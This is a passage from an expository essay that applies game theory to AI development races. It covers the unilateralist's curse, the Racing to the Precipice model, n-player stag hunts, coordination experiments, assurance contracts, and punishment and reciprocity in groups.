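Another objection is that people who defied their peers have often done good. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this objection, and Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that in the past excessive deference may have offset the curse. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts their argument but thinks institutions already limit the problem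 in many areas. For example, a chemist can safely send a doubtful drug candidate on to trials because the trials will check for side effects. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and thinks future AI combines all three.

### Races with any number of teams

Commercial or national rivals have a further reason to be careless, since caution can make them lose the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

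A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum *μ* determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If *μ* is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by dropping its precautions.

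If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all choose the same safety level *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers *s* by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. Lowering *s* also makes disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the loss at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so teams choose that level, or complete safety if that number is above 1. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, two teams choose complete safety, five choose 0.4 and ten choose 0.2.

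If every team knows every capability, the strongest team wins, and it only needs to be fast enough to deter the runner-up from cutting corners to overtake it. With a lead of Δ, it chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, up to 1. The average lead among *n* teams is *μ*/(*n* + 1), so with more teams the leader has less room for caution. If each team knows only its own capability *c*, it chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1, so weaker teams take greater risks. Similarly, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often.

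The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give the following risks of disaster when *e* is 0.5.

| What teams know | *μ* | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Only their own | 1 | 56% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 1 | 42% | 67% | 82% |
| Only their own | 6 | 2.1% | 0.5% | 3.8% |

In the top three rows, more teams mean more danger. Armstrong and colleagues point out an exception in the last row. When capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. At this level of enmity, though, five teams are safer than two only if the risk with two is already below about 5%, and the risk rises again with ten teams.

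The table also shows that knowing more about capabilities can make teams less safe. When *μ* is 1, two teams are completely safe if they know nothing about their capabilities, but not if they learn their own or each other's. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. Secrecy would also hinder the verification that a treaty between states would need.

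They suggest encouraging teams to merge and reducing the enmity between them. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, study one way to reduce enmity, in which firms promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. Losing the race then matters less, because the winner keeps less. If firms pledge half the prize and regard such donations as 40% as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 0.8 has the same effect on safety as an enmity of 0.5 without the pledge. For two teams with *μ* = 1 and full information, the risk falls from 59% to 42%. The proposed clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so each new competitor is one more that could block it by refusing.

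### Why a contest for a prize gives a different answer

Economists often model races as contests in which rivals spend money to win a prize. In the standard version, *n* identical rivals compete for a prize worth *V*, and each wins with a probability equal to its share of total spending. If a rival spends *x* and total spending is *X*, another unit of spending raises its chance of winning by (*X* − *x*)/*X*². The rival stops adding money when the expected gain from another unit, *V*(*X* − *x*)/*X*², equals the unit's cost of 1. Identical rivals spend the same amount, so *X* = *nx*, and each spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*².

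| Number of rivals | Spending per rival | Total spending | Average net gain per rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25*V* | 0.50*V* | 0.25*V* |
| 5 | 0.16*V* | 0.80*V* | 0.04*V* |
| 10 | 0.09*V* | 0.90*V* | 0.01*V* |

In this contest, each rival tries less hard as the field grows, while in *Racing to the Precipice* each team usually cuts more corners. Contestants spend less because they lose their money whether or not they win, and each unit of it adds less to their chance of winning in a larger field. In the race where nobody knows any team's capability, cutting corners hurts a team only if it wins. With more teams, each wins less often, but cutting corners still adds as much to its chance of winning, so it cuts more.

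AI developers make both kinds of choice. Money spent on chips is gone whoever wins, while skipping a safety test may do a developer little harm if a rival finishes first. A new competitor could therefore lead the others to spend less on computing and test less. In the contest model, each of ten rivals can also expect a net gain of only 1% of the prize, so a fixed entry cost above that would keep some from competing.

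Even if each developer races less hard as more join, the overall risk can grow, depending on whose systems can cause a disaster. Suppose each developer's chance of causing a disaster is proportional to its spending in the contest, and is 10% when two compete and 3.6% when ten compete. If only the winner's system can cause a disaster, the risk falls from 10% to 3.6% with ten developers instead of two. If any developer's system can cause one, and accidents are independent, the risk rises from 19% to 31%.

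## Stag hunts with many players

In Rousseau's story, the deer escapes unless every hunter stays at his post, and the party can have more than two hunters. In an *n*-player stag hunt, each player chooses between cooperating and a safe action. Cooperating gives a higher payoff than the safe action if enough others cooperate, and a lower one if they do not. Everyone cooperating and everyone choosing the safe action are both equilibria. "Enough" may mean all *n* players or some smaller number *m*, in which case the game has a threshold.

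### Trusting one partner and trusting nine

With Skyrms's payoffs (3 for a hare, 4 for a share of the stag and nothing for a failed stag hunt), a hunter with one partner does better hunting stag only if that partner is more than 75% likely to come. If the hunt needs nine partners, the chance that all nine come has to exceed 75%. If they decide independently, each must be about 97% likely to come. A hunter who thinks each of the nine is 90% likely to come would choose to hunt stag with any one of them, for an average payoff of 3.6. With all nine, the average payoff drops to about 1.5, because they all come just 39% of the time.

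David Hume made the same point about draining a meadow. He thought two neighbours could easily agree to do it, but a thousand people could not. With Skyrms's payoffs, each of the thousand would need to be 99.97% sure that each of the others would help.

A threshold greatly changes how confident each hunter must be in each of the others. If ten hunters set out and *m* of them are enough to catch the stag, the required confidence is as follows.

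| Stag hunters needed out of ten | Confidence needed in each of the others |
|---|---|
| 10 | 97% |
| 9 | 89% |
| 7 | 71% |
| 5 | 50% |

When seven of ten hunters are enough, a hunter needs slightly less confidence in each of the others than in a single indispensable partner. Large stag hunts are therefore hard more because they need everyone than because the party is large. These figures assume that the hunters decide independently. If all nine partners listen to the same rumours and always act alike, 75% confidence is enough, as it is with one partner.

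In Skyrms's stag hunt, hare hunters get no share of the stag, but many benefits of caution in AI would also reach developers who are not cautious. Free riding then returns whenever the benefit doesn't require every developer to take part. Suppose a safeguard costs each of ten developers 1 to adopt and is worth 4 to every developer once seven have adopted it. If all ten adopt it, any one of them could drop out and save 1 without losing the benefit. The stable outcomes are that nobody adopts it or that exactly seven do, so strictly speaking this is no longer a stag hunt. It would be one if the threshold were ten, and a volunteer's dilemma if the threshold were one. Lowering the threshold reduces how much the developers need to trust one another, but creates a dispute over who is exempt.

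### The RAND stag hunt with ten countries

This section extends the two-country model of Abraham and colleagues with arithmetic that is not theirs. It keeps the values that made the two-country game a stag hunt: 10 for the winner, 2 for every other country, and a loss of 3 for every country if any of them accelerates. In the two-country example, a country that accelerates alone is three times as likely to win as its cautious rival. The simplest way to extend this to more countries is a lottery in which each cautious country holds one ticket and each accelerating country holds three.

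If all *n* countries hold back, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance to 3/(*n* + 2). Winning is worth 8 more than losing, so its gain is

8 × (3/(*n* + 2) − 1/*n*) = 8 × 2(*n* − 1)/(*n*(*n* + 2)).

This comes to 2 for two countries, peaks at 2.1 for three, and falls to 1.2 for ten. It never reaches the cost of 3, so universal restraint is an equilibrium for any number of countries. By this measure, ten countries look safer than two.

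Now suppose each country thinks that every other country has a 15% chance of accelerating, independently of the rest. A country that accelerates loses 3 only if nobody else was going to accelerate, since otherwise the damage would happen anyway. With two countries, the expected loss is 0.85 × 3 = 2.55, which exceeds the gain of 2, so restraint is best. With ten, the chance that all nine others hold back is 23%, so the expected loss falls to about 0.69. The expected gain is about 1.02, which is below 1.2 because other accelerators would hold extra tickets as well. Accelerating is now best, even though each country trusts each of the others as much as before.

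To hold back, a country needs to be 67% confident that its rival will do the same when there are two countries, 86% confident in each of the others when there are five, and 89% when there are ten. The required chance that all the others hold back falls from 67% with two countries to 35% with ten, because a country that accelerates alone has less to gain. The required confidence in each country still rises because adding countries that decide independently lowers the chance that all of them hold back faster than it lowers the required chance.

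The restraint equilibrium depends on an assumption about who causes the harm. If the countries suffer harm only when an accelerating country wins, two countries still face a stag hunt, because the gain of 2 from accelerating alone is less than the harm of 0.75 × 3 = 2.25. With three countries, the gain of 2.1 exceeds the harm of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and accelerating becomes dominant. Adding one country therefore turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country would accelerate even if it trusted the others to show restraint.

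### Minimum-effort experiments

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the classic experiments on whether this arithmetic deters people. Each participant chose an effort from 1 to 7 without communicating. The payoff was 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times the participant's own effort. Each participant earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but someone who chose 7 while another member chose 1 earned 10 cents. After each round the experimenters normally announced only the lowest choice.

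It is an equilibrium for everyone to choose the same effort level, whatever that level is, and everyone prefers the equilibrium at 7. But if the others will choose either 7 or 1, a participant should choose 7 over 1 only if the chance that all of them choose 7 is above one half. With one partner, the participant must therefore be more than 50% confident that the partner will choose 7, and with fourteen, more than about 95% confident in each.

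In all seven groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest choice was 1, the minimum effort, in every round after the third. Twelve of fourteen pairs who stayed together reached 7, the maximum. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, attributes the difference to how easily one player's low choice disrupts high effort in each group. A few low choices barely affect the average return to high effort in a large population that meets in random pairs, but when everyone plays in one group, a single low choice makes low effort the better reply for everyone else.

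Playing repeatedly with the same partner also helped the fixed pairs succeed, in addition to their small size. When participants changed partners every round, their choices showed no clear trend. Someone with a fixed partner can choose 7 at a small loss in one round to persuade the partner to choose 7 in the next, but this is not worth doing if the partner is about to change. Frontier developers also face the same few rivals year after year, but there are more than two of them.

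The experimenters also removed the cost of effort for several rounds. Choosing 7 then carried no risk, and 96% of participants were doing so by the fifth round. When the cost returned, 84% of participants dropped to choosing 1 within five rounds. A subsidy for caution might likewise work only while it lasts.

Later experiments tested group sizes between two and fourteen. Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* collects their results after five rounds of play.

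| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

The largest drop comes when a third player is added. Some of the rows are based on very few groups, but the pattern is consistent across all of them, and it suggests that a two-player stag hunt is a poor guide even to a three-player game. The data also come from the hardest case, in which one careless member spoils the result for everyone.

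### Growing a group from a coordinated pair

Weber suspected that large firms manage to coordinate because they started small. In each session, he had two of twelve students play for several rounds, then added the others, almost always one at a time, over a total of 22 rounds. Everyone knew the schedule. In nine sessions the newcomers saw the lowest choice from every earlier round, and in three they did not. Five other groups started with all twelve students.

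All five groups that started large fell to a minimum of 1. All three groups whose newcomers knew nothing of the group's past also fell to 1 by the time they had eight members. Of the nine groups with informed newcomers, three kept the minimum at 7 up to twelve members, and two others kept it at 3 or above for at least two rounds at full size. Another three had fallen to 1 by the time the twelfth member joined.

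Slow growth therefore helped but did not guarantee success, and with so few sessions the statistical evidence is modest. Comparing whole groups, Weber reports significance levels of only about 0.1 and 0.07. The economist Omar Al-Ubaydli also points out that a group that keeps failing after a bad start may not be trapped by its past, because a group of risk-averse people would fail in every round anyway. Five of Weber's sessions partly address this concern, since they took place at the same university with the same growth schedule. The two with informed newcomers both stayed at 7 until everyone had joined, while the three without them all ended at 1.

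Newcomers' expectations can also hurt coordination. In one session the minimum fell by one as the group grew, and members began to anticipate the drop and lower their choices in advance. In a follow-up experiment, Weber let participants act as managers and set the pace of growth. All four managers expanded too fast at first, and the minimum fell. Two of them started again, grew more slowly, and built groups of twelve with minimums of 6 and 7.

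In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (2017), Yang, Xu and colleagues let participants leave or merge their groups in a game where larger groups could earn more. Large groups with efficient outcomes prevailed in most communities. They had formed around small "seed" groups that tolerated an occasional low choice. The economist Chris Starmer and his colleagues measured how close the members of real groups felt to one another. The closest groups were very likely to reach the better equilibria, mainly because their members expected more of each other, and a pre-registered replication showed the same pattern.

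Chen and Chen reported in 2011 that a sense of shared group identity improved coordination, but a large replication project found no such effect in 2016. *Best practices in replication* (2021) traced the discrepancy to whether participants had common information, and found the effect only when they did. It seems each player must know the situation and also know that the others know it.

For AI, Weber's results suggest starting an agreement with two or three developers, then admitting others who can inspect its record. But the students waiting to join his game earned a fixed amount and could not affect it until they joined, whereas developers outside an agreement keep building systems. If one careless developer is enough to cause a disaster, an agreement among a few careful developers gives them little protection. The method fits better when cooperation benefits the members even before others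 join, as with sharing information about attacks on their systems.

### Are most prisoner's dilemmas really stag hunts?

The discussion so far assumes that the players are in a stag hunt. Abram Demski argues in *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* that they usually are. Most apparent prisoner's dilemmas are repeated, he says, and repetition allows different strategies. Like a stag hunt, the repeated game has a bad equilibrium as well as cooperative ones. There are many cooperative equilibria, and they favour different players, so the hard part is agreeing on one.

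A reviewer of the post objected to the premise about repetition, arguing that human lives are finite, so every human game has a last possible round, and backward induction from that round rules out cooperation. Vanessa Kosoy replied that cooperation can be an equilibrium if nobody knows which round will be the last, and can be very nearly one even if players do know. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, a player who defects only in the last of a hundred rounds raises its average payoff from 3 to 3.01, so slightly imprecise players may not defect at all. Kosoy's reply answers the objection for most of ordinary life, but it fits an AI race less well, because one round may deliver a prize that ends the game, as in the repeated RAND model.

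Another commenter asked why repetition should turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt, when the two games have different payoffs and either can be repeated. Demski answered that the players' real options are strategies for the whole series of rounds. Skyrms's calculation with the Trigger strategy supports this, provided another round is likely enough. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma still differs from a stag hunt in a way that favours cooperation. Demski notes that a tit-for-tat player who meets a constant defector does almost as well as anyone could, because it loses out only in the first round, like a stag hunter who can switch to hares as soon as the partner fails to appear.

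The claim that there are many cooperative equilibria rests on the folk theorem, which holds, roughly, that if players are patient enough, threats can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than it could secure alone. Demski's example uses payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Alice announces that she will cooperate two thirds of the time, and that she will defect forever if Bob ever defects. If Bob always cooperates, she averages 2⅓ and he averages 1⅓. Permanent defection would give him only 1, so he should accept if he believes the threat. If he instead makes the same demand of Alice and neither yields, both end up with 1.

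Demski compares this to two friends who want to meet at a pub but prefer different pubs. Each gets a payoff of 20 if they meet at their own favourite, 10 if they meet at the other pub, and at most 2 if they don't meet. Neither wants to exploit the other, but they may still fail to meet. An agreement on AI could fail in the same way. The leader would prefer a limit that froze every developer at its present level, while those catching up would prefer a common ceiling. Either limit might be better for all of them than none.

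Demski says that agreement gets harder with more parties, but his diagrams cover only two players, as he acknowledged in the comments. A simple case supports him. If players choose at random between two equally attractive standards, two players match half the time, while ten all match once in 512 tries. If the players talk beforehand, they avoid most of that problem, but they still have to negotiate, and any one of the ten may hold out for better terms. However, identical players with only two options have nothing to dispute, because equal treatment is the obvious solution, so Demski's argument applies when the players differ.

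A second reviewer checked the thesis against five examples of the prisoner's dilemma listed on Wikipedia. He thought climate negotiations, personal relationships and the Cold War arms race were more like disputes over which cooperative outcome to choose. He thought advertising was not, since the law restricts what rival companies may say to one another. He counted doping in sport as support for the thesis because athletes' representatives can negotiate over testing rules, although an individual athlete's choice still looked like a prisoner's dilemma with an authority that punishes cheats. His count of four out of five rests on his own judgement of a few cases, so "most" remains a conjecture. Advertising and doping, the two cases that fit less well, are also the relevant ones for AI developers, who are commercial rivals and have no common authority to test them.

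### Thresholds, public commitments and assurance contracts

If the players face a stag hunt, they need assurance more than enforcement. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes verification and assurance as the hard part of an agreement between two sides. Both get harder when every player has to verify what all the others are doing and be assured that they will cooperate.

Players can commit publicly, one after another. Suppose a hunt needs all ten of its hunters, who join in turn, and each later hunter is 95% likely to join if everyone before has. The first hunter faces a 63% chance that all nine others will follow, which is below the 75% that Skyrms's payoffs require. The fifth faces a 77% chance that the remaining five will follow, which is high enough to justify joining. Only the first four hunters face odds below the threshold, so an outsider who wanted the hunt to succeed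 would do best to insure them against failure.

This works only if a commitment is visible and hard to reverse. Announcements alone are much weaker in large groups. Weber notes that communication helps small groups coordinate, but large groups still find it difficult even when they can talk. Private assurances are weaker still, because a player who has received one does not know whether the others have.

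An assurance contract removes the risk of going first. Each signatory promises to cooperate only if at least *m* players sign, and if fewer sign, nobody is bound. In the ten-player hunt with *m* = 10, a player who signs gets 4 if everyone signs and 3 otherwise, since the signatories can still hunt hare. A player who refuses always gets 3, so signing is never worse, however little the players trust one another. Treaties that take effect only after a minimum number of ratifications have this form.

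Such a contract can even solve a prisoner's dilemma if a court enforces it. Take the ten developers, where each one that shows restraint gives up 2.5 and adds 1 to everyone's payoff, including its own. If the contract needs all ten signatures, each developer gets 7.5 when it takes effect and 0 when it does not, so nobody gains by refusing to sign. But one stubborn or mistaken developer can block it. If each is independently 90% likely to sign, all ten do so only 35% of the time. A threshold of eight would raise the contract's chance of taking effect to 93% if the developers remained equally willing to sign. They probably would not, because with eight signatures the outsiders get 8 each and the signatories only 5.5.

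The contract also has to name the right threshold. If a safeguard works only when at least seven developers use it, a contract that binds only five burdens them without making the safeguard work. Even if everyone signs, some may not comply. In the ten-country extension of the RAND model, restraint is worthwhile for a country only if it is about 89% sure that each of the others will also show restraint. If inspections are so poor that each signatory still has a 15% chance of accelerating in secret, that confidence is only 85%, so even a country that wants the agreement to succeed should accelerate.

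## Reciprocity and punishment in groups

An agreement that no court enforces depends on how its members will respond when one of them breaks it. Between two players, tit-for-tat is a simple way to respond, because only one player could be to blame and only that player is punished.

The rule "copy the previous move" is ambiguous in a group, because the other players may have made different moves. If one of ten developers accelerates while nine show restraint, the nine could retaliate against any defection, but then a single defector ends all restraint. If they retaliate only when several developers defect at once, one developer can accelerate unpunished. That developer gets 9 per round while the others get 6.5, so all ten would prefer to be the exception.

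Retaliation also harms the developers that kept the agreement. In the ten-developer game, each developer's restraint is worth 1 to every developer, so one that accelerates in retaliation takes 1 from the offender and 1 from each of the eight that complied. Those eight then see two developers accelerating, and they can't tell the punisher from the offender unless they remember who accelerated first.

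Mistakes also do more damage in larger groups. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the two take turns defecting from then on. If three or more players each cooperate only when all the others cooperated in the previous round, one accidental defection makes everyone else defect in the next round. Every player has then seen another player defect, so they all defect from then on.

Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*, suggest a proportional version as the more natural extension. Each player cooperates with a probability equal to the share of the others who cooperated in the previous round. If one of ten players defects by mistake, each of the other nine defects with probability one ninth in the next round, so on average there is again one defector. The number of defectors then changes by chance until everyone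 cooperates or everyone defects. Because it has no tendency to rise or fall, the group returns to full cooperation nine times out of ten, provided nobody makes another mistake first.

### How patient the players must be

Suppose each of *n* players can contribute 1 in every round. A common pool multiplies the contributions by *r*, which lies between 1 and *n*, and divides the total equally among all players. If everyone contributes, each player gains *r* − 1. If only one player does not contribute, that player gains *r*(*n* − 1)/*n*.

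The harshest threat is Trigger, under which one defection leaves everyone with 0 from then on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Nash had already described this strategy in his comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment, and had seen that it is an equilibrium when two players repeat the game indefinitely. With *n* players, let δ be the discount factor, the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. Contributing for ever is worth (*r* − 1)(1 + δ + δ² + …), or (*r* − 1)/(1 − δ). Defecting is worth *r*(*n* − 1)/*n* once and nothing afterwards. Contributing is at least as good if

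δ ≥ (*n* − *r*)/(*r*(*n* − 1)).

When *r* is 1.6, the discount factor must be at least 0.25 for two players, 0.5 for four and 0.58 for ten. This minimum never exceeds 1/*r*, or 0.625, however large the group is, so players in a group of a thousand need only slightly more patience than players in a group of ten.

This calculation keeps *r* fixed, so each player's return on its own contribution shrinks as the group grows. If that return stays the same instead, cooperation requires less patience from players in larger groups, because a defector has more to lose. In the developer game, where restraint costs 2.5 and gives everyone 1, three developers need a discount factor of 0.75, while ten need only 0.17.

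Players must be more patient for a milder threat to sustain contributions. If nine players use proportional tit-for-tat and a tenth always defects, the nine reduce their contributions by only about a ninth per round. With *r* at 1.6, contributing is then the best reply only if δ is at least 0.93, compared with 0.58 under the harsh threat. With fifty players, δ must be at least 0.99.

### How many reciprocators a group needs

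Patience is enough to sustain cooperation once everyone is reciprocating. In 1988, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson asked how a population could reach that state. In their model, members of a large population form random groups of *n*, and each group plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some players always defect. Others cooperate in the first round and continue only if enough other members cooperated in the previous round. Strategies that earn more become more common.

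Boyd and Richerson found that reciprocators can persist once they are common, but that the initial share they need rises quickly with group size. In the contribution game, a reciprocator who keeps cooperating only if everyone else does loses 1 − *r*/*n* in the first round, compared with a defector in the same position, and gets something back only if all *n* − 1 partners are also reciprocators. With *r* at 1.6 and δ at 0.9, these reciprocators do better than defectors when they make up more than 4% of the population in pairs, 48% in groups of four, 81% in groups of ten and 97% in groups of fifty. More tolerant reciprocators would become established more easily, but defectors could then persist among them.

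Takezawa, in *Revisiting 'The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups'*, calls the pessimistic conclusion premature. He keeps the model but lets players adjust their contributions according to the others' average, instead of stopping altogether, and reports that this change alone alters the results significantly. Random sorting also poorly describes a few developers who know one another and choose whom to deal with. Boyd and Richerson's result is better evidence about how cooperation might arise among strangers than about whether an existing agreement can last.

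### Why mistakes matter more than patience

Suppose every player means to contribute but fails in 1% of rounds, perhaps through a misunderstanding. The chance that all n players contribute in a given round is 0.99ⁿ. Under the harsh threat, the first failure ends cooperation.

| Players | Average number of rounds until the first slip | Value of cooperation to each player |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 20 |
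| 10 | 10 | 5.7 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The last column uses *r* = 1.6 and very patient players (δ = 0.99). Without mistakes, cooperation would be worth 60 to each player in a group of any size.

Mistakes also weaken the threat, because players have less to lose when cooperation is going to collapse soon anyway. In the condition for cooperation, δ × 0.99ⁿ replaces δ. For ten players, the required discount factor rises only from 0.58 to 0.65. For fifty players, 0.99ⁿ is 0.605, below the required 0.617, so the condition fails however patient the players are.

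A group can do better by forgiving. Suppose ten players respond to any defection by withholding contributions for two rounds and then start again. They cooperate in about 84% of rounds and spend the other 16% punishing accidental defections. The threat still deters deliberate defection if δ is at least about 0.94. The players must agree in advance on how long the punishment lasts, since a player who resumes contributing too late looks like a new defector.

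### What the folk theorem promises

Demski's argument relied on the folk theorem, under which threats among patient players can sustain any attainable outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on that player. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved in 1986 that these threats can be credible, meaning that the players would want to carry them out.

With more than two players, the proof also requires that the players' payoffs can vary independently of one another. Two players can punish each other at the same time. In a larger group, punishing one player may lower the punishers' own payoffs, so they need a reward afterwards, and the reward must not also go to the player they punished. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which this is impossible. Each of three players picks one of two options, and all three get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Two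 players could hold the third to 0 by picking different options. But however the players randomize, at least two of them each pick the same option with probability at least one half, so the third can match them at least a quarter of the time. Since everyone's payoff is the same, any later reward or penalty affects all three equally, and no equilibrium gives an average payoff below one quarter.

The developer game satisfies the condition, since one developer can gain while the rest lose. If at least three of the ten developers show restraint, all ten are better off than if everyone accelerates. Sufficiently patient developers could sustain any of the 968 such arrangements, as well as schemes in which they take turns, but they could also all accelerate forever. The theorem gives no reason to expect one of these outcomes over another.

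The theorem also assumes that everyone sees what everyone else did. If players see only the total contributed, a player in a pair can tell when the other failed to contribute, but a player in a group of ten can't tell which of the other nine was responsible. Economists have extended the theorem to games where players see only imperfect signals, but those extensions need further conditions on what the signals reveal.

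### How much one player can control

According to *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, a single player has very limited control over the others when there are many of them and they make mistakes. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player in a two-player repeated prisoner's dilemma can fix a linear relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the other player does. This suggested that one player's control might be greater than people had thought. Strategies that fix such a relation are called zero-determinant strategies, and tit-for-tat is one of them because it makes the two average payoffs equal.

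Hilbe and colleagues proved that these strategies exist in social dilemmas with any number of players. If π is the player's own average payoff, the strategy makes the average payoff of the others

*s*π + (1 − *s*)*l*,

where the player chooses *s* and a baseline *l* within limits that depend on the game. With *s* = 1 the strategy is fair: the player gets exactly what the others get on average. Proportional tit-for-tat does this in the contribution game. An extortionate strategy sets *l* to the payoff from mutual defection and *s* between 0 and 1, so the others receive only a fraction *s* of any gain the player makes above that baseline. With *s* = 0 the player decides what the others get on average.

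Fair strategies work in groups of any size, but the other strategies weaken as groups grow. In the contribution game with *r* = 1.6, a player facing one opponent can claim any multiple of the opponent's gain. In a group of ten, a player can claim at most 3.3 times the others' average gain, and in very large groups 2.7 times. One player can fix the others' average payoff only in groups of up to five. In a group of ten, this takes three players using the same strategy, and four can claim any multiple of the others' average gain. In the volunteer's dilemma, players can fix the others' payoff only if all but one of the group join in. Pan, Hao and colleagues (2015) likewise found in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* that a single player can fix the total payoff of the rest only when the group or the multiplier is small.

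A strategy can enforce a relation between payoffs without enforcing cooperation. In a two-player game, the best reply to an extortionate strategy is to always cooperate. In a larger group, the other players do best collectively by always cooperating, but each may still prefer to let the rest cooperate. A fair strategy has the same limitation because it only matches its player's payoff to the average of the others' payoffs, so a constant defector can earn more than that average while someone else earns less.

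The results of Hilbe and colleagues are simplest when the game never ends. *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs* (Govaert and Cao, 2019) shows that when later rounds count for less, a player can enforce a given relation only if the discount factor exceeds a threshold. The range of possible strategies then also depends on group size and the player's probability of cooperating in the first round.

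### Aiming the punishment

Much of the trouble so far comes from each player having to choose one action for the whole group. In *Navigating the N-Person Prisoners' Dilemma*, Tcaci and Huyck compared two versions of a simulation that placed one learning program among players who used tit-for-tat. In the first version, every player chose a separate action towards each of the others. In the second, every player chose one action for the whole group, and the tit-for-tat players responded in proportion to the number of cooperators. The table shows how often the learning program cooperated near the end of 5,000 rounds.

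| Tit-for-tat players | Separate action for each partner | One action for the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 93% | 68% |
| 6 | 94% | 48% |
| 24 | 92% | 12% |

The first version is a collection of two-player games, so, as expected, group size makes little difference there. The learner also remembered only the last few rounds. In a group of three, a learner with a longer memory and more weight on future rewards reached about 72% cooperation, even when it had to take the same action toward everyone.

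Most shared benefits cannot be split into exchanges between pairs, but a group can keep one common action and add a separate penalty for defectors. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested this with 112 students in Zurich. Each student played twenty rounds in groups of four, ten with a chance to punish and ten without. Each member received 20 tokens per round, and each contributed token paid 0.4 tokens to every member, which is the contribution game with *r* = 1.6. In the rounds with punishment, members then saw what each of the others had given and could pay to reduce any other member's earnings. Each punishment point took away 10% of the target's earnings for that round. One point cost 1 token, three cost 4, and ten cost 30.

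Selfish players who know when the game ends should never pay for this, and by backward induction they should not contribute either. On average, the students contributed the following amounts out of 20 tokens.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| New groups every round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New groups every round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
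| Same group throughout, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the fixed groups, 82.5% of students gave everything in the last round with punishment, while 53% gave nothing in the last round without it. Contributions jumped in the first round after the experimenters introduced the punishment stage, so the threat of punishment raised contributions before anyone had carried it out. Seeing individual contributions probably didn't cause the jump, because in Fehr and Gächter's 1999 working paper, groups that saw them but could not punish gave no more than groups that saw only the total.

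The students mostly punished those who gave little. In the fixed groups, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the average of the others received 6.8 punishment points on average, which destroyed about two thirds of that person's earnings. Students who received points after giving less than the full 20 tokens gave more in the next round in 89% of cases, by 4.6 tokens on average. In the same two economists' 2002 follow-up, cooperation again flourished when members could punish and broke down when they could not. The economists attributed the punishment to anger at defectors, since those who punished gained nothing from it.

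Each punishment directly reduces the group's total earnings, because both the punisher and the punished lose tokens. Groups with fixed membership earned less with punishment than without it for the first three rounds and more from the fourth round on, with a gain of roughly 20% in the last round. Groups whose membership changed every round earned more with punishment only in the last two rounds. The early losses matter for an agreement that could break down early.

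### Who pays, and who gets punished

Suppose three members contribute all 20 of their tokens and the fourth contributes nothing. The fourth earns 44 tokens, compared with 32 if it had contributed everything, and the others earn 24 each. Three punishment points are needed to make withholding contributions unprofitable, since two leave the fourth member with 35.2 tokens and three leave it with 30.8. If each contributor assigns one point, each pays 1 token, and any of them could save that token by leaving the punishment to the other two.

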